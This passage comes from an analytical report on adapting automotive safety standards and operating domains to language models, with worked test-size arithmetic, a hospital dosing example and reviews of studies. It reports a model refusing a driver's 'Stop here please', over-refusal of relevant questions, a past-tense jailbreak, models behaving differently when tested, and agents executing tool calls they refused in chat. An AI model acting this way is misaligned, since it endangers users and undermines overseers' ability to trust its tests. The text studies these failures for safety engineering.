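Every factor then needs its own evidence, or a reason why old data is sufficient. The formula also assumes that analysts have already identified every combination that can cause the harm, which is a strong assumption for a car and a much stronger one for a model with no defined use.

### The zero-failure rule

The size of the test follows from a short calculation. If a model gives a wrong answer with probability p, independently each time, the chance that it answers n requests without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). Testers want a model with an unacceptable error rate to have only a small chance α of passing. So they require

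e^(−pn) ≤ α, which gives n ≥ −ln(α) ÷ p.

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is almost exactly 3. To show an error rate below 1 in 20,000, slightly stricter than the dosing assistant's limit, testers need about 60,000 requests without an error. If the hospital has no pharmacist, the limit is 1 in 365,000 and the same model needs about 1.1 million error-free requests. Testing against the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours would take 3 billion hours without one, or 60 years for a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year.

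The 95% is easy to misread. It means that a model exactly at the limit would pass only one test in 20, not that a model which passes is 95% likely to be good enough. The rule is also hard on good models. One that errs once in 100,000 requests, five times better than required, fails the 60,000-request test almost half the time. Testers can be more forgiving if they allow some errors and lengthen the test to compensate:

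| Errors allowed | Requests needed to show a rate below 1 in 20,000 | Chance that a model with a rate of 1 in 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 95,000 | 75% |
| 2 | 126,000 | 87% |
| 3 | 155,000 | 93% |

They must choose the row before they start. Betschinske and colleagues warn against extending a test after a failure, because this gives a bad system a second chance to pass by luck.

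A small sample can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) tested language models as part of a vehicle's controls with a sample of 30, which was enough to find refusals and long delays that could endanger people. Thirty successes in a row would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 10%.

Running the test on a language model takes little effort compared with driving a car for millions of kilometres, but checking the answers takes a lot of work. If a pharmacist spends two minutes on each, checking 60,000 answers takes 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

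### Ways to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues assess ten ways to reduce test driving. They conclude that none can fully replace it.

The crudest way to shorten the test is to accept less confidence. According to the paper, the standard sets no minimum and uses 67% in its example. By the formula above, raising the confidence level from 67% to 99% makes the test about 4.2 times as long. (The paper gives 4.6, which would be right for a starting point of 63%.) Betschinske and colleagues regard lowering the confidence level without a good argument as a major threat to the result.

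It is better to concentrate testing on the triggering condition. Suppose the dosing assistant makes mistakes only when it has to convert units, which 1 question in 100 requires. An overall error rate of 1 in 20,000 is then 1 in 200 among conversions, and 600 conversion questions without an error would be enough. That is a hundredth of the number needed when testing on all questions, but it is enough only if the model makes no mistakes elsewhere. Testers would also have to estimate how often conversion questions occur, and the uncertainty in that estimate would add to the uncertainty in the error rate.

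Testers can also overrepresent difficult cases and then weight the results by how common each case really is, a technique called importance sampling. This too requires knowing the real frequencies. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had applied it to test driving on real roads.

Analysts can use Bayesian statistics to reduce the number of new tests: they form a prior belief about the failure rate from evidence on earlier versions, then update it with new results. But small changes to software can change its behaviour a lot, and there is no standard method for turning old evidence into a prior. Developers who retrain a model are likely to face the same difficulty.

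Redundancy helps when harm requires two independent channels to fail. A deployer could ask two models for every dose and stop if they disagree. If each model erred once in 150 requests and the errors were independent, both would be wrong about once in 22,500 requests. Testers could check each model's error rate with a few hundred requests. But independence is doubtful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, notes that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they process information in similar ways.

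In extreme value analysis, researchers measure how close cars came to colliding and extrapolate from these near misses to actual collisions. In some studies, their estimates matched accident statistics with far less driving than counting collisions would require. For a dose, the size of the error could replace closeness to a collision, but it is hard to think of an equivalent measure for most of what a language model writes.

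### What counts as a representative request

The first editions of the same review discuss using SOTIF for general-purpose AI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) listed it among techniques that could be useful, but said it was not yet clear how to obtain quantitative safety guarantees. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called SOTIF "particularly relevant" because a general-purpose system may operate correctly and still be dangerous in unforeseen circumstances. The 2026 edition's tables of risk-management methods include safety cases and probabilistic risk assessment but not SOTIF.

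The 2025 edition also states the main obstacle, which is that model testing can support reliable quantitative conclusions about risk only with strong assumptions about how people will use the model, and these are hard to justify for a general-purpose technology. It adds that some harms, such as toxicity and bias, are hard to define objectively. The zero-failure rule needs a definition of failure, so for these harms testers would first have to decide what counts as a failure.

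The same arithmetic applies to language models, but the n requests tested must be a random sample of those the model will receive in use. ISO notes that a validation target depends on the target markets and operational scenarios. For a car, engineers can plan test routes that reflect the roads where customers will drive. A model without a defined use has no equivalent distribution of requests to sample from, so its error rate depends on which distribution the testers choose.

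Suppose a model wrongly answers 1 in 50 questions about doses for newborns and makes no other mistakes. In a general hospital where 1 question in 1,000 is about newborns' doses, its error rate is 1 in 50,000, well within the limit of 1 in 20,000. In a neonatal ward where every question is about them, its error rate is 1 in 50, which is 400 times the limit. Both rates are equally correct descriptions of the model.

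Sampling from all of a model's traffic does not solve this. In the earlier example, about 1% of requests went to the dosing assistant and the rest to marketing copy. A random sample of 60,000 would contain about 600 dosing questions. If the model answered all 60,000 correctly, testers could put its overall error rate below 1 in 20,000, but its error rate on dosing questions only below about 1 in 200.

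Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, are even less representative. The 2026 edition describes a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. It also reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently when tested. Even questions copied exactly from real use may not show how such a model behaves outside the test.

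The rule also assumes that errors are independent. A thousand nurses may ask a model the same question and get the same wrong answer, so a test with many near-identical questions provides less evidence than one with as many distinct questions.

The method fails against deliberate attackers. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets past a model's safeguards. A random test would need about 3 billion prompts to have a 95% chance of including one. But an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random, and can reuse and publish one that works. The safeguards then fail with a probability close to 1 for anyone who copies it. According to the 2026 edition, researchers have got past safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

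ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising an automated car. It excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks on vehicles. A developer can therefore use SOTIF for the risk of wrong doses, but not for the risk that somebody will use the model to help make a weapon, which most capability thresholds address.

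### Whether usage logs could supply the distribution

A developer that runs a model on its own servers may be able to record what people ask, and those logs are the obvious source for a distribution of requests. Carmakers similarly record sensor data on test drives and replay it through new software, so they don't have to repeat the drives after every change. Betschinske and colleagues say this works only if the sensors stay the same, because old recordings don't show what different sensors would have detected.

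In one respect, language models suit this method better than cars do. A logged question is exactly the text that the new model would receive, so, unlike recorded driving data, it is not affected by a change of sensors. The logs can also be very large, and few car manufacturers could match their coverage of rare events. By the zero-failure rule, a single day's log of 10 million requests has at least a 95% chance of containing any given kind of question that makes up at least 1 in about 3.3 million requests.

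Replay works less well for long conversations, because the user's second message replies to the old model's first answer and might have been different if the new model had answered. The problem is worse for agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, because each step changes the files or websites that the next one acts on.

Old logs would also underrepresent the harder questions that people bring to a better model. The gap is largest when the model has a new ability, because old logs can't include any use of it. If anyone can download a model's weights, most use takes place on other people's computers, and the developer has no logs of it.

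A developer with good logs could measure the error rate p for each common use. It would still have to learn from deployers how low p must be, because logs seldom record what happened after the answer. The 2026 edition says that limited access to real interaction data hinders independent evaluation.

The hospital is in a much better position because its defined use makes an ordinary SOTIF validation possible. It can draw 60,000 questions at random from its own records, put them to the new model and have pharmacists check the answers. It also knows how many errors its pharmacists miss, so it can set the limit as well as test against it.

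A developer could try releasing the model to a few deployers first, collecting their logs and outcomes, and testing the model against the distribution of uses in that data before releasing it more widely. The results would hold for those deployers and others like them, but the developer would need a new sample for a different kind of deployer that joined later, such as a neonatal ward.

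## ISO/PAS 8800 and language models in vehicles

Like the hospital, a carmaker that buys a language model knows what it will use the model for but had no say in how the developer trained it. The main guidance on AI in cars is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 describes how engineers should develop an AI component to meet a safety requirement, but the requirement has to come from an analysis of the vehicle.

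### Scope and status

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles, except mopeds. It deals mainly with machine learning, without going into particular methods such as deep neural networks. It extends two existing standards, adapting ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 (SOTIF) for an AI system that works as built but isn't good enough. It also covers some systems outside the scope of SOTIF, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance.

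*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains which parts of a car each document covers. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and the trained models inside it. ISO 26262 still covers the complete vehicle function and all conventional parts, including ordinary software that prepares the model's inputs.

Whether ISO/PAS 8800 covers the development of a language model depends on where the model runs. The specification excludes the development of AI elements that are not part of the vehicle, but includes the vehicle's interactions with them. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the carmaker must deal with the risk of a wrong or late answer, but the specification does not govern how the developer built the model. A copy installed in the car would be fully in scope.

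The specification contains no figure for acceptable risk. ISO explains that uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low residual risk. Instead, each project has to write its own assurance argument, a safety case for the vehicle's AI parts.

In March 2026 ISO dropped a plan to publish *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* as another publicly available specification. On 7 October it registered two projects for a full International Standard: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts will refine these requirements for specific methods. The German standards body DIN also lists two supporting reports begun in June 2026, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*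 and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. All of this work is at an early stage, and the 2024 edition remains in use.

### The workflow

Hawkins (2025) works through the specification in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI, the British standards body. The engineers who build the AI system start with safety requirements from the vehicle-level analysis. They then define the input space, meaning everything the system may have to process, in two ways. The semantic definition describes the situations in which the vehicle must operate safely, as an operational design domain. The syntactic definition describes the data, for example the size and resolution of the camera's images.

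Next, the engineers turn the requirements into more detailed ones for the AI system. They must trace each one to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of poor performance, and justify why the detailed requirements are reasonable.

If the AI system can't meet a requirement, or meets it only in part of the input space, the engineers must report this to the team responsible for the vehicle. That team can then change the design. Skoglund and colleagues mention restricting the conditions in which the system operates, adding different sensors or algorithms, and building in redundancy. The engineers develop the assurance argument throughout this work, adding evidence as each stage produces it.

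### From missed stop signs to camera frames

Hawkins applies the workflow to a component that recognises road signs for an automated car. An analysis under ISO 26262 first sets how many stop signs the component may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins does not give this number or the arithmetic that follows from it, but invented figures show how the derivation could work.

Suppose the car is allowed to miss 0.01 stop signs per 1,000 miles and meets 100 signs over that distance. The limit is then 1 missed sign in 10,000. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the component can fail on some of them without the car missing the sign. The number of failures the car can tolerate depends on the frame rate and on the software that decides when to brake. If this software checks 10 frames and brakes when at least 6 show a sign, a component that recognises the sign in 95% of frames will cause a miss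 about once in 16,000 signs, which is within the limit. If the software needs 7 frames out of 10, the same component will cause a miss about once in 970 signs, or about ten times the limit.

The car must also detect the sign early enough to stop without braking hard. If it needs a second to collect its frames and can slow by only 4 metres per second every second on a wet road, it can stop within 80 metres from about 48 mph. From 60 mph it would need about 117 metres. Hawkins's first requirement combines these considerations by stating that the component must detect stop signs on the car's planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames where a sign is within 80 metres.

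A second requirement limits false detections, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. The wording is ambiguous, but it seems to mean that where there is no sign, the component must report none in more than 99% of frames. At 10 frames a second, that would allow a false detection about every 10 seconds. This could be tolerable if the braking software waits until several frames show a sign, or checks the car's GPS position against the likely locations of signs.

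The third requirement is that the component locate each sign to within 1.2 metres of its true position. Otherwise, the car might brake on a motorway for a sign that applies only to the exit.

| Step | Fact about the vehicle or its roads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit missed signs | Harm that a missed sign could cause | Permitted misses per 1,000 miles |
| Convert this to a limit for each sign | Number of stop signs the car meets per 1,000 miles | Permitted chance of missing a sign |
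| Convert this to a limit for each frame | Camera's frame rate and the braking software's rule | Detection in 95% of frames |
| Set the distance | Top speed and worst-case braking | 80 metres |
| Limit false detections | Use of GPS or other data to check a detection | No false detection in over 99% of frames |
| Limit the position error | Road layout and the direction signs face | 1.2 metres |

Every row depends on the vehicle or the roads it uses. A supplier that built a sign detector without knowing which car it was for could measure the detector's detection rate but could not derive the 95%.

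One weakness of the derivation is that my invented figures treat frames as independent, when a branch that hides a sign in one frame may hide it in every frame.

A component that detected 19 out of 20 signs in all of their frames, and the twentieth in none, would meet the 95% requirement if engineers pooled the frames from all signs. The car would miss 5 signs per 1,000 miles, 500 times the limit in the example. To prevent this, engineers would have to apply the 95% requirement to each sign separately or limit missed signs directly.

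Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one score for the machine-learning component, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The score, from 0 to 1, reflects how many signs the component finds, how many of its detections are right, and how closely its boxes fit the signs. Engineers still have to show that 0.90 is strict enough. Hawkins suggests showing that a box poor enough to fail the score also breaks the 1.2-metre limit, but safety depends on the converse, that any error above 1.2 metres fails the score.

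The component must reach 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction. In the example, the chosen model reached 0.90 only up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. Hawkins notes that the vehicle team might respond to such a finding by limiting the level of fog in which the car can operate.

### The missing breakdown

Much of the stop-sign derivation takes place before ISO/PAS 8800 applies. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) criticise the specification for this in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system. That system lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling and colleagues argue that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break down the vehicle's acceptance criterion into error rates or similar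 targets for the AI component, but that those standards don't provide such a breakdown for Level 3 and above.

Werling and colleagues start with a lane-keeping system that the driver supervises. A simple limiter can prevent violent steering, and the driver can correct gentler errors. The limit for the remaining risk might be one failure to keep the lane per 1,000 hours, which engineers can check by driving the whole car. Without a driver ready to intervene, the sensors and software have to be far more reliable, and testing the whole car would take too long. ISO 26262 calls for engineers to resolve every error they identify, which is impossible for a perception system because it will inevitably miss something occasionally. ISO 21448 suggests dividing the vehicle's limit among its components but, according to Werling and colleagues, is vague about how to do it.

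*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) also notes that safety analyses and system-level requirements must be in place before the ISO/PAS 8800 process begins. ISO states in the introduction that hazard and risk analysis is outside the document's scope, so the criticism applies mainly to the standards that are supposed to supply that analysis. It still matters to anyone who hopes to use ISO/PAS 8800 to set a limit for a general-purpose model, because the specification only helps once a limit exists.

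Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, show how hard the step can be. Their example is a component that checks whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. They require it to be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in 10 hours. They also require it to produce a confidence score at least five times a second. If each score counts as a classification, five a second comes to 180,000 in 10 hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The two limits make sense together only if a "false classification" means something rarer than a single wrong output.

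Abbaspour and colleagues propose checking the component's limits against a vehicle-level target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification every 10 hours is one per 1,000 km, so no more than 1 in 1,000 false classifications may lead to an undesired event. Whether that is realistic depends on the roads and on how quickly drivers notice the mistake. The researchers would tighten the component's limits if tests showed too much risk. They offer their figures only as a proof of concept.

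Werling and colleagues instead model the whole system statistically. In a simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. Allowing for the uncertainty in these small counts, they estimate that the combined system fails about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Supporting the same estimate by testing the system as a single unit would take about 100,000 stops without a failure. The reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently and on knowing the system's design well enough to model it. A carmaker that buys access to a closed language model knows little about the model's design.

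### Spoken commands in Talk2Drive

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli, Littler and Palin, June 2026) tested language models in a driving task using Talk2Drive, an open-source system that lets a driver control a car by voice. The speech-recognition model Whisper transcribes the driver's words, and a language model interprets them and selects a script that operates the vehicle.

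The researchers tested four language models on 30 standard commands, 10 each for motorway driving, intersections and parking. They spoke every command into a laptop's microphone and turned off the system's memory of earlier runs. They then compared each model's choice of script with that of a simple keyword rule.

| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Agreement with the keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
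| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 17 of 30 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 21 of 30 (70.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 18 of 30 (60.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 seconds for the language model alone | 105.1 seconds | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |

The other delays include speech recognition, which took between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds on average. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 25 metres during GPT-3.5 Turbo's mean delay, about 51 metres during Claude Opus 4.5's mean delay, and almost 1.5 km during Gemini's longest delay. The researchers dropped a fifth model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because it was too slow to test.

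The paper concludes that models which reason at length before answering are "entirely unsuitable" for cars. That goes further than the evidence, which comes from two preview models in one configuration. The more useful finding is that the longest delay can be much longer than the average, and a safety requirement has to limit the longest.

GPT-3.5 Turbo made the most striking error. When the driver said "Stop here please" at an intersection, it replied that it could not assist with the request. The other three models and the keyword rule all chose the script for stopping.

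The agreement figures do not measure accuracy. Feakins and colleagues stress that the keyword rule is not ground truth, so a model that disagrees with it may have understood the driver better. When the driver said "Please speed up", the rule and all four models chose a lane change to the left, although a driver might reasonably have expected the car just to accelerate.

The models also received different text, because the researchers spoke the commands again for each run. In Claude's run, Whisper returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the system then selected a move to the left. In Gemini's run, Whisper transcribed "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" as "you", but the model still chose to stop, which happened to be right. Both cases show a hazard in the system as a whole, since it acted on almost no information, but they are little help in judging which language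 model is better.

The researchers also caution against drawing general conclusions from only 30 commands. The gap between 17 and 21 matches could easily be chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023 and the other three models from late 2025, and developers have since released newer ones. The refusal came from the oldest model, so it is weak evidence about what current models would do.

A larger test would still need a limit to compare its results with. If a carmaker allowed the system to fail to carry out 1 stop command in 10,000, the zero-failure rule would require about 30,000 commands without a failure. The right limit depends on the car, because a driver watching the road can press the brake if the system doesn't stop the car, but a passenger in a car without pedals can't.

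### Value alignment and the bought-in model

Feakins and colleagues treat the refusal as a failure of value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 defines as AI behaviour that fits human values and "the expected human intent of the system". Developers train general-purpose models to refuse some requests because they could cause harm, but in a moving car the refusal itself may cause harm.

The specification has little on the subject. In ISO's final draft, a clause called "Alignment of intention" takes up about a page of an information-only annex. Carmakers could also treat the refusal as an ordinary SOTIF problem, in which a harmless phrase triggers dangerous behaviour. They would then have something more definite to test than agreement with human values.

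Feakins and colleagues list five measures for value alignment from the specification and match them to methods for language models. Some are available to a carmaker that buys a model, while others depend largely on the developer:

| Measure | Method for a language model | Can the carmaker apply it to a bought-in model? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Searching for inputs that produce harmful behaviour | Yes, in its own vehicle system |
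| Robustness testing | Varying the inputs for a well-defined task | Yes |
| Ethical framework | Assessing whether the system's use is ethically acceptable | Yes, but this doesn't change the model |
| Value specification | Written instructions to the model, known as a system prompt | Yes, though its effect in safety-critical uses is largely untested |
| Reward modelling | Further training on human or AI feedback | Usually not, unless the developer provides the weights or a training service |

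A carmaker can therefore find many faults that it cannot correct inside the model. Instructions are the easiest remedy, but they depend on the same model following them, and some safety researchers have criticized relying on a model to guard against its own faults. Further training can also do damage. Feakins and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which training on apparently harmless data had unintended effects.

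The carmaker also cannot control the original training data, to which ISO/PAS 8800 devotes a long clause. For the stop-sign component, Hawkins starts with about 52,000 images from German roads, removes signs not used in the UK and adds synthetic images where heavy rain is underrepresented. A carmaker cannot edit text this way when a developer collected it from the web before the carmaker chose the model.

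The remaining option is to put safeguards around the model. Skoglund and colleagues describe such a safeguard for an AI component that estimates a battery's charge. A simple non-AI monitor checks the battery's voltage and temperature, and can block an estimate that might lead to dangerous overheating. If the monitor can intervene in every kind of failure, engineers can apply the strictest safety requirements to it alone. Otherwise, the AI component must still meet some of those requirements.

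For voice control, a carmaker could have a keyword rule handle requests to stop before they reach the language model. This would have prevented the refusal in Talk2Drive, but a crude rule would also stop the car when the driver said "Don't stop here". The carmaker would have to limit both missed and false stops, as Hawkins does for signs. Commands such as "The front vehicle is weird" are harder to handle. The battery monitor can check the AI's estimate against voltage and temperature, but a monitor for spoken commands has no independent measurement of what the driver meant. It could block a lane change when another car is in the way, but it couldn't tell whether the driver wanted to change lanes.

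## Writing an operating domain for a language model

A deployer that can't correct a model it bought can still restrict where the model is used. Carmakers write down such restrictions in an operational design domain (ODD), and Khlaaf wants people who assess general-purpose models to do the same. A hospital could then set its injury limit and run its tests for one written domain instead of for everything the model can do.

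### Domains for automated driving

The usual definition of an ODD comes from SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation. An ODD is the set of conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", including limits on weather, location, time of day, traffic and roads. A later standard, ISO 34503, sorts these conditions into scenery, environment and moving objects.

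An ODD is most useful when the car can measure the conditions that define it, detect that it is about to leave them, and respond safely. A system that works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h can measure the car's speed and look up the road on a map. If the traffic speeds up, the system prompts the driver to take over, and it stops the car if nobody does.

Even for cars, the written conditions are often vague. *ODD-diLLMma*, by Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum, compared the published domains of ten commercial driving systems. General Motors excludes "rain" and comma.ai excludes "heavy rain", while Tesla uses one term for some features and the other for its Full Self-Driving (Beta). None gives a rate in millimetres per hour. The researchers also checked 1,000 images from two comma.ai datasets against the company's domain, and found that 46% of the images from one dataset and 42%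 from the other fell outside it. The share in all the data is probably lower, because half the images came from cases where versions of the software steered very differently. One image showed a hiking trail, which broke none of the written conditions.

### Khlaaf's categories and risk index

Khlaaf replaces road conditions with five categories: the application (such as human health or finance), the users and other people involved, the vector (the part of the system through which harm can arise), protected characteristics (such as age and race), and assets (such as data and money). The category for people includes nine roles for a "human in the loop", so a hospital would have to decide whether its pharmacist is there to correct errors, take responsibility for them, or slow the process down.

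Assessors work through combinations of these categories and list the hazards each one suggests. They score each hazard with a number for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and a letter for likelihood, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Khlaaf takes this hazard risk index from a US military safety standard. The assessors then propose safeguards, score the hazard again, and repeat until no undesirable risk remains. In Khlaaf's example, a skin cancer classifier misses cancers on non-white skin because its training data underrepresents some groups. She scores this hazard 2B (critical and probable).

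For the dosing assistant, assessors who combine human health, nurses, typed questions and age might identify an overdose for a newborn as a hazard. The overdose could kill, so its severity is 1. If the assessors think it remote, the score is 1D. They might then revise the domain to exclude newborns, which would lower the score to 1E provided that the software enforces the exclusion.

The weak point of the risk scores is the letter, which stands for likelihood. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood outside the scope of her paper and calls it an open problem for machine learning. Without an estimate, the difference between 1D and 1E is a matter of opinion. Her index also doesn't mark which scores are acceptable, so a deployer needs an acceptance criterion before using it. The categories help identify hazards, but most are not conditions a system could monitor while it runs, and Khlaaf doesn't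 specify a fallback.

### A domain for the dosing assistant

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for banks, comes closer to an operating document. It covers AI agents that act through software tools. The deployer states how much the agent does on its own, the domain it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. Each tier of autonomy has its own fallback. At tier T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. At T4, no one approves actions in advance, so the system must be able to reach a tested safe state by itself. The deployer also lists the changes that void the claim, such as a new use or a new model version that could behave differently.

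A hospital could write a domain for the dosing assistant in a similar form. The entries here are invented:

| Line | What the hospital writes | Can software check it at run time? |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Suggest a dose of a medicine that a doctor has already chosen | Partly; a second model can classify the question, with some errors |
| Users | Nurses on adult wards | Yes, through the login, unless colleagues share one |
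| Patients | Aged 18 or over, with a current weight and a kidney test from the past week | Yes, from the patient record |
| Medicines | 200 named medicines, as tablets or injections | Yes, by matching names against the list |
| Language | English | Mostly; very short questions are hard to classify |
| Tools | Reads the patient record and the hospital's dosing guide, and can change neither | Yes, through access permissions |
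| Autonomy | Suggests a dose, but can't prescribe or order one | Yes, through the same permissions |
| Human check | A pharmacist approves each dose before the nurse sees it | The approval, yes; the pharmacist's attention, no |
| Exit signals | Missing data, an unlisted medicine, a patient under 18, a question off the task, no approval within ten minutes | As reliably as the checks above |
| Fallback | Show no dose, give the reason, and refer the nurse to the on-call doctor | Yes, and staff can rehearse it |

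The easiest lines of the operating domain to check are those about the patient, the medicine and the permissions. The software should check these against the hospital's databases, not the conversation. If a nurse types "adult, 70 kg" for a newborn, the model can't detect the error from the conversation, but the patient's record shows the age.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) applies the same principle to an agent that responds to computer incidents. Separate code, not the language model, decides whether a human approval is valid, and a monitor blocks destructive steps if the approval is missing or out of date. The monitor blocked the step in both cases in a four-run demonstration, which illustrates the mechanism but is too small to measure how often it fails.

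Human review is harder to verify. Hsu and colleagues would not accept a setting that requires approval as proof that anyone reviews the agent's work. They look in the logs for evidence that reviewers take time over decisions and sometimes edit or reject proposals. They class an agent as T3, whatever its settings, if its reviewers approve by reflex. They also suggest planting incorrect proposals to measure how many the reviewers catch, and intercepting the rest before they take effect.

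The hospital could plant errors to test its assumption that the pharmacist catches 95% of wrong doses. If the pharmacist missed 10 out of 200, the result would match the assumption, but the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 9%. Injuries rise in proportion to missed errors, so the hospital's estimate of harm would be uncertain by a factor of nearly four.

### How well instructions keep a model in scope

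The cheapest way to enforce a domain is to describe it in the system prompt and tell the model to refuse everything else. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested this with 21 prompts, each of which turned a model into an assistant with one purpose, such as scheduling medical appointments. They asked each assistant questions within its purpose, unrelated exam questions, and the same exam questions reworded to look relevant. These are some of the results in English:

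| Model | Relevant questions accepted | Unrelated questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

One failure also made others more likely. After Llama-3.3, acting as a human-resources assistant, answered one disguised question, its refusal rate for others fell from 69% to 3%.

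Adding a reminder after each question to go back to the system prompt raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85%, while its acceptance of relevant questions fell by about one percentage point. With the same reminder, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 94% of disguised questions, up from 37%, but its acceptance of relevant questions fell from 97% to 57%. A hospital would therefore also have to set a limit on how often the model refuses relevant questions.

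All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But even the best result in the last column is a failure rate of about 1 in 120. That may be tolerable for a scheduling assistant that answers an exam question, but far too high for an assistant that suggests doses for patients outside its domain. The exam questions are also far outside the assistants' purposes. A hospital should worry more about questions just over the boundary, such as one about a listed medicine for a patient of 17. *AgentBoundary* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests agents closer to the boundary. It keeps the tools and workflow the same, changes only the facts that make an action authorised or forbidden, and counts unnecessary refusals as well as forbidden actions.

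Agents pose a further problem because they may carry out requests that they would refuse in chat. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat responses with tool calls on 2,304 prompts and found that models often went ahead with a tool call for a request they refused in chat. In the worst cases, they did so for 66% of the refused requests. Testing such an agent only in chat would overstate its safety. The hospital therefore has good reason to deny the assistant write access to patient records instead of telling it not to change them.

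### Small domains for guards

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put little trust in the AI component itself and prefer to surround it with guards, simpler components that check its actions and can override them. A single guard for every situation tends to be crude and to intervene too often, so they propose several, each with its own small domain, or "micro-ODD". A forward radar with emergency braking may be enough in traffic, but on a highway a guard that uses cameras to look further ahead and adjusts the speed would be better. A detector recognises the current conditions and selects the matching guard. Engineers must be able to show that the detector is reliable, but Bloomfield and Rushby think its task may be simple enough to do without AI.

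The hospital could do something similar. For tablets, a guard would compare the suggested daily total with the maximum in the dosing guide. For injections, another guard would multiply the patient's recorded weight by the maximum dose per kilogram. With a maximum of 5 mg per kg and a 70 kg patient, it would block any dose above 350 mg. The detector only has to look up the medicine and how the nurse will give it. All of this is conventional software, so the usual methods of functional safety apply.

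The injection guard would stop a tenfold overdose of 3,500 mg but would let through 300 mg for a patient who needed 100 mg. It limits the worst errors and leaves smaller ones to the pharmacist. It also needs numbers to compare. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard for a language model often cannot perceive the context without using AI itself, which was also the difficulty with spoken commands in cars.

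### A mathematical limit on straying

Guards and refusal tests give no guarantee against a prompt nobody has tried. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) offers a limit that holds for every possible prompt, including an attacker's. In its method, VALID, a general model L writes an answer, then a small guide model G, trained only on text in the domain, estimates how probable that answer is. G doesn't receive the user's prompt, so rewording the prompt can't change the probability G gives to a particular answer.

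Let x be the prompt and y an answer of N tokens (words or parts of words). The system accepts the answer only if

L(y given x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where a lower k makes the test stricter. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in all, and then the system declines to answer. The chance that L writes a particular answer in one attempt and that the system accepts it is at most the right-hand side. Over T attempts, the chance of that answer is therefore at most

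T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

Suppose k is 5, the system makes one attempt and the answer has 20 tokens. If the guide gives each token of an off-topic answer a probability of about 1 in 1,000 (2^−10), the limit is 2^(100 − 200), or about 1 in 10^30. If it gives each token of a medical answer a probability of 1 in 8, the limit is far above 1, so it doesn't restrict that answer.

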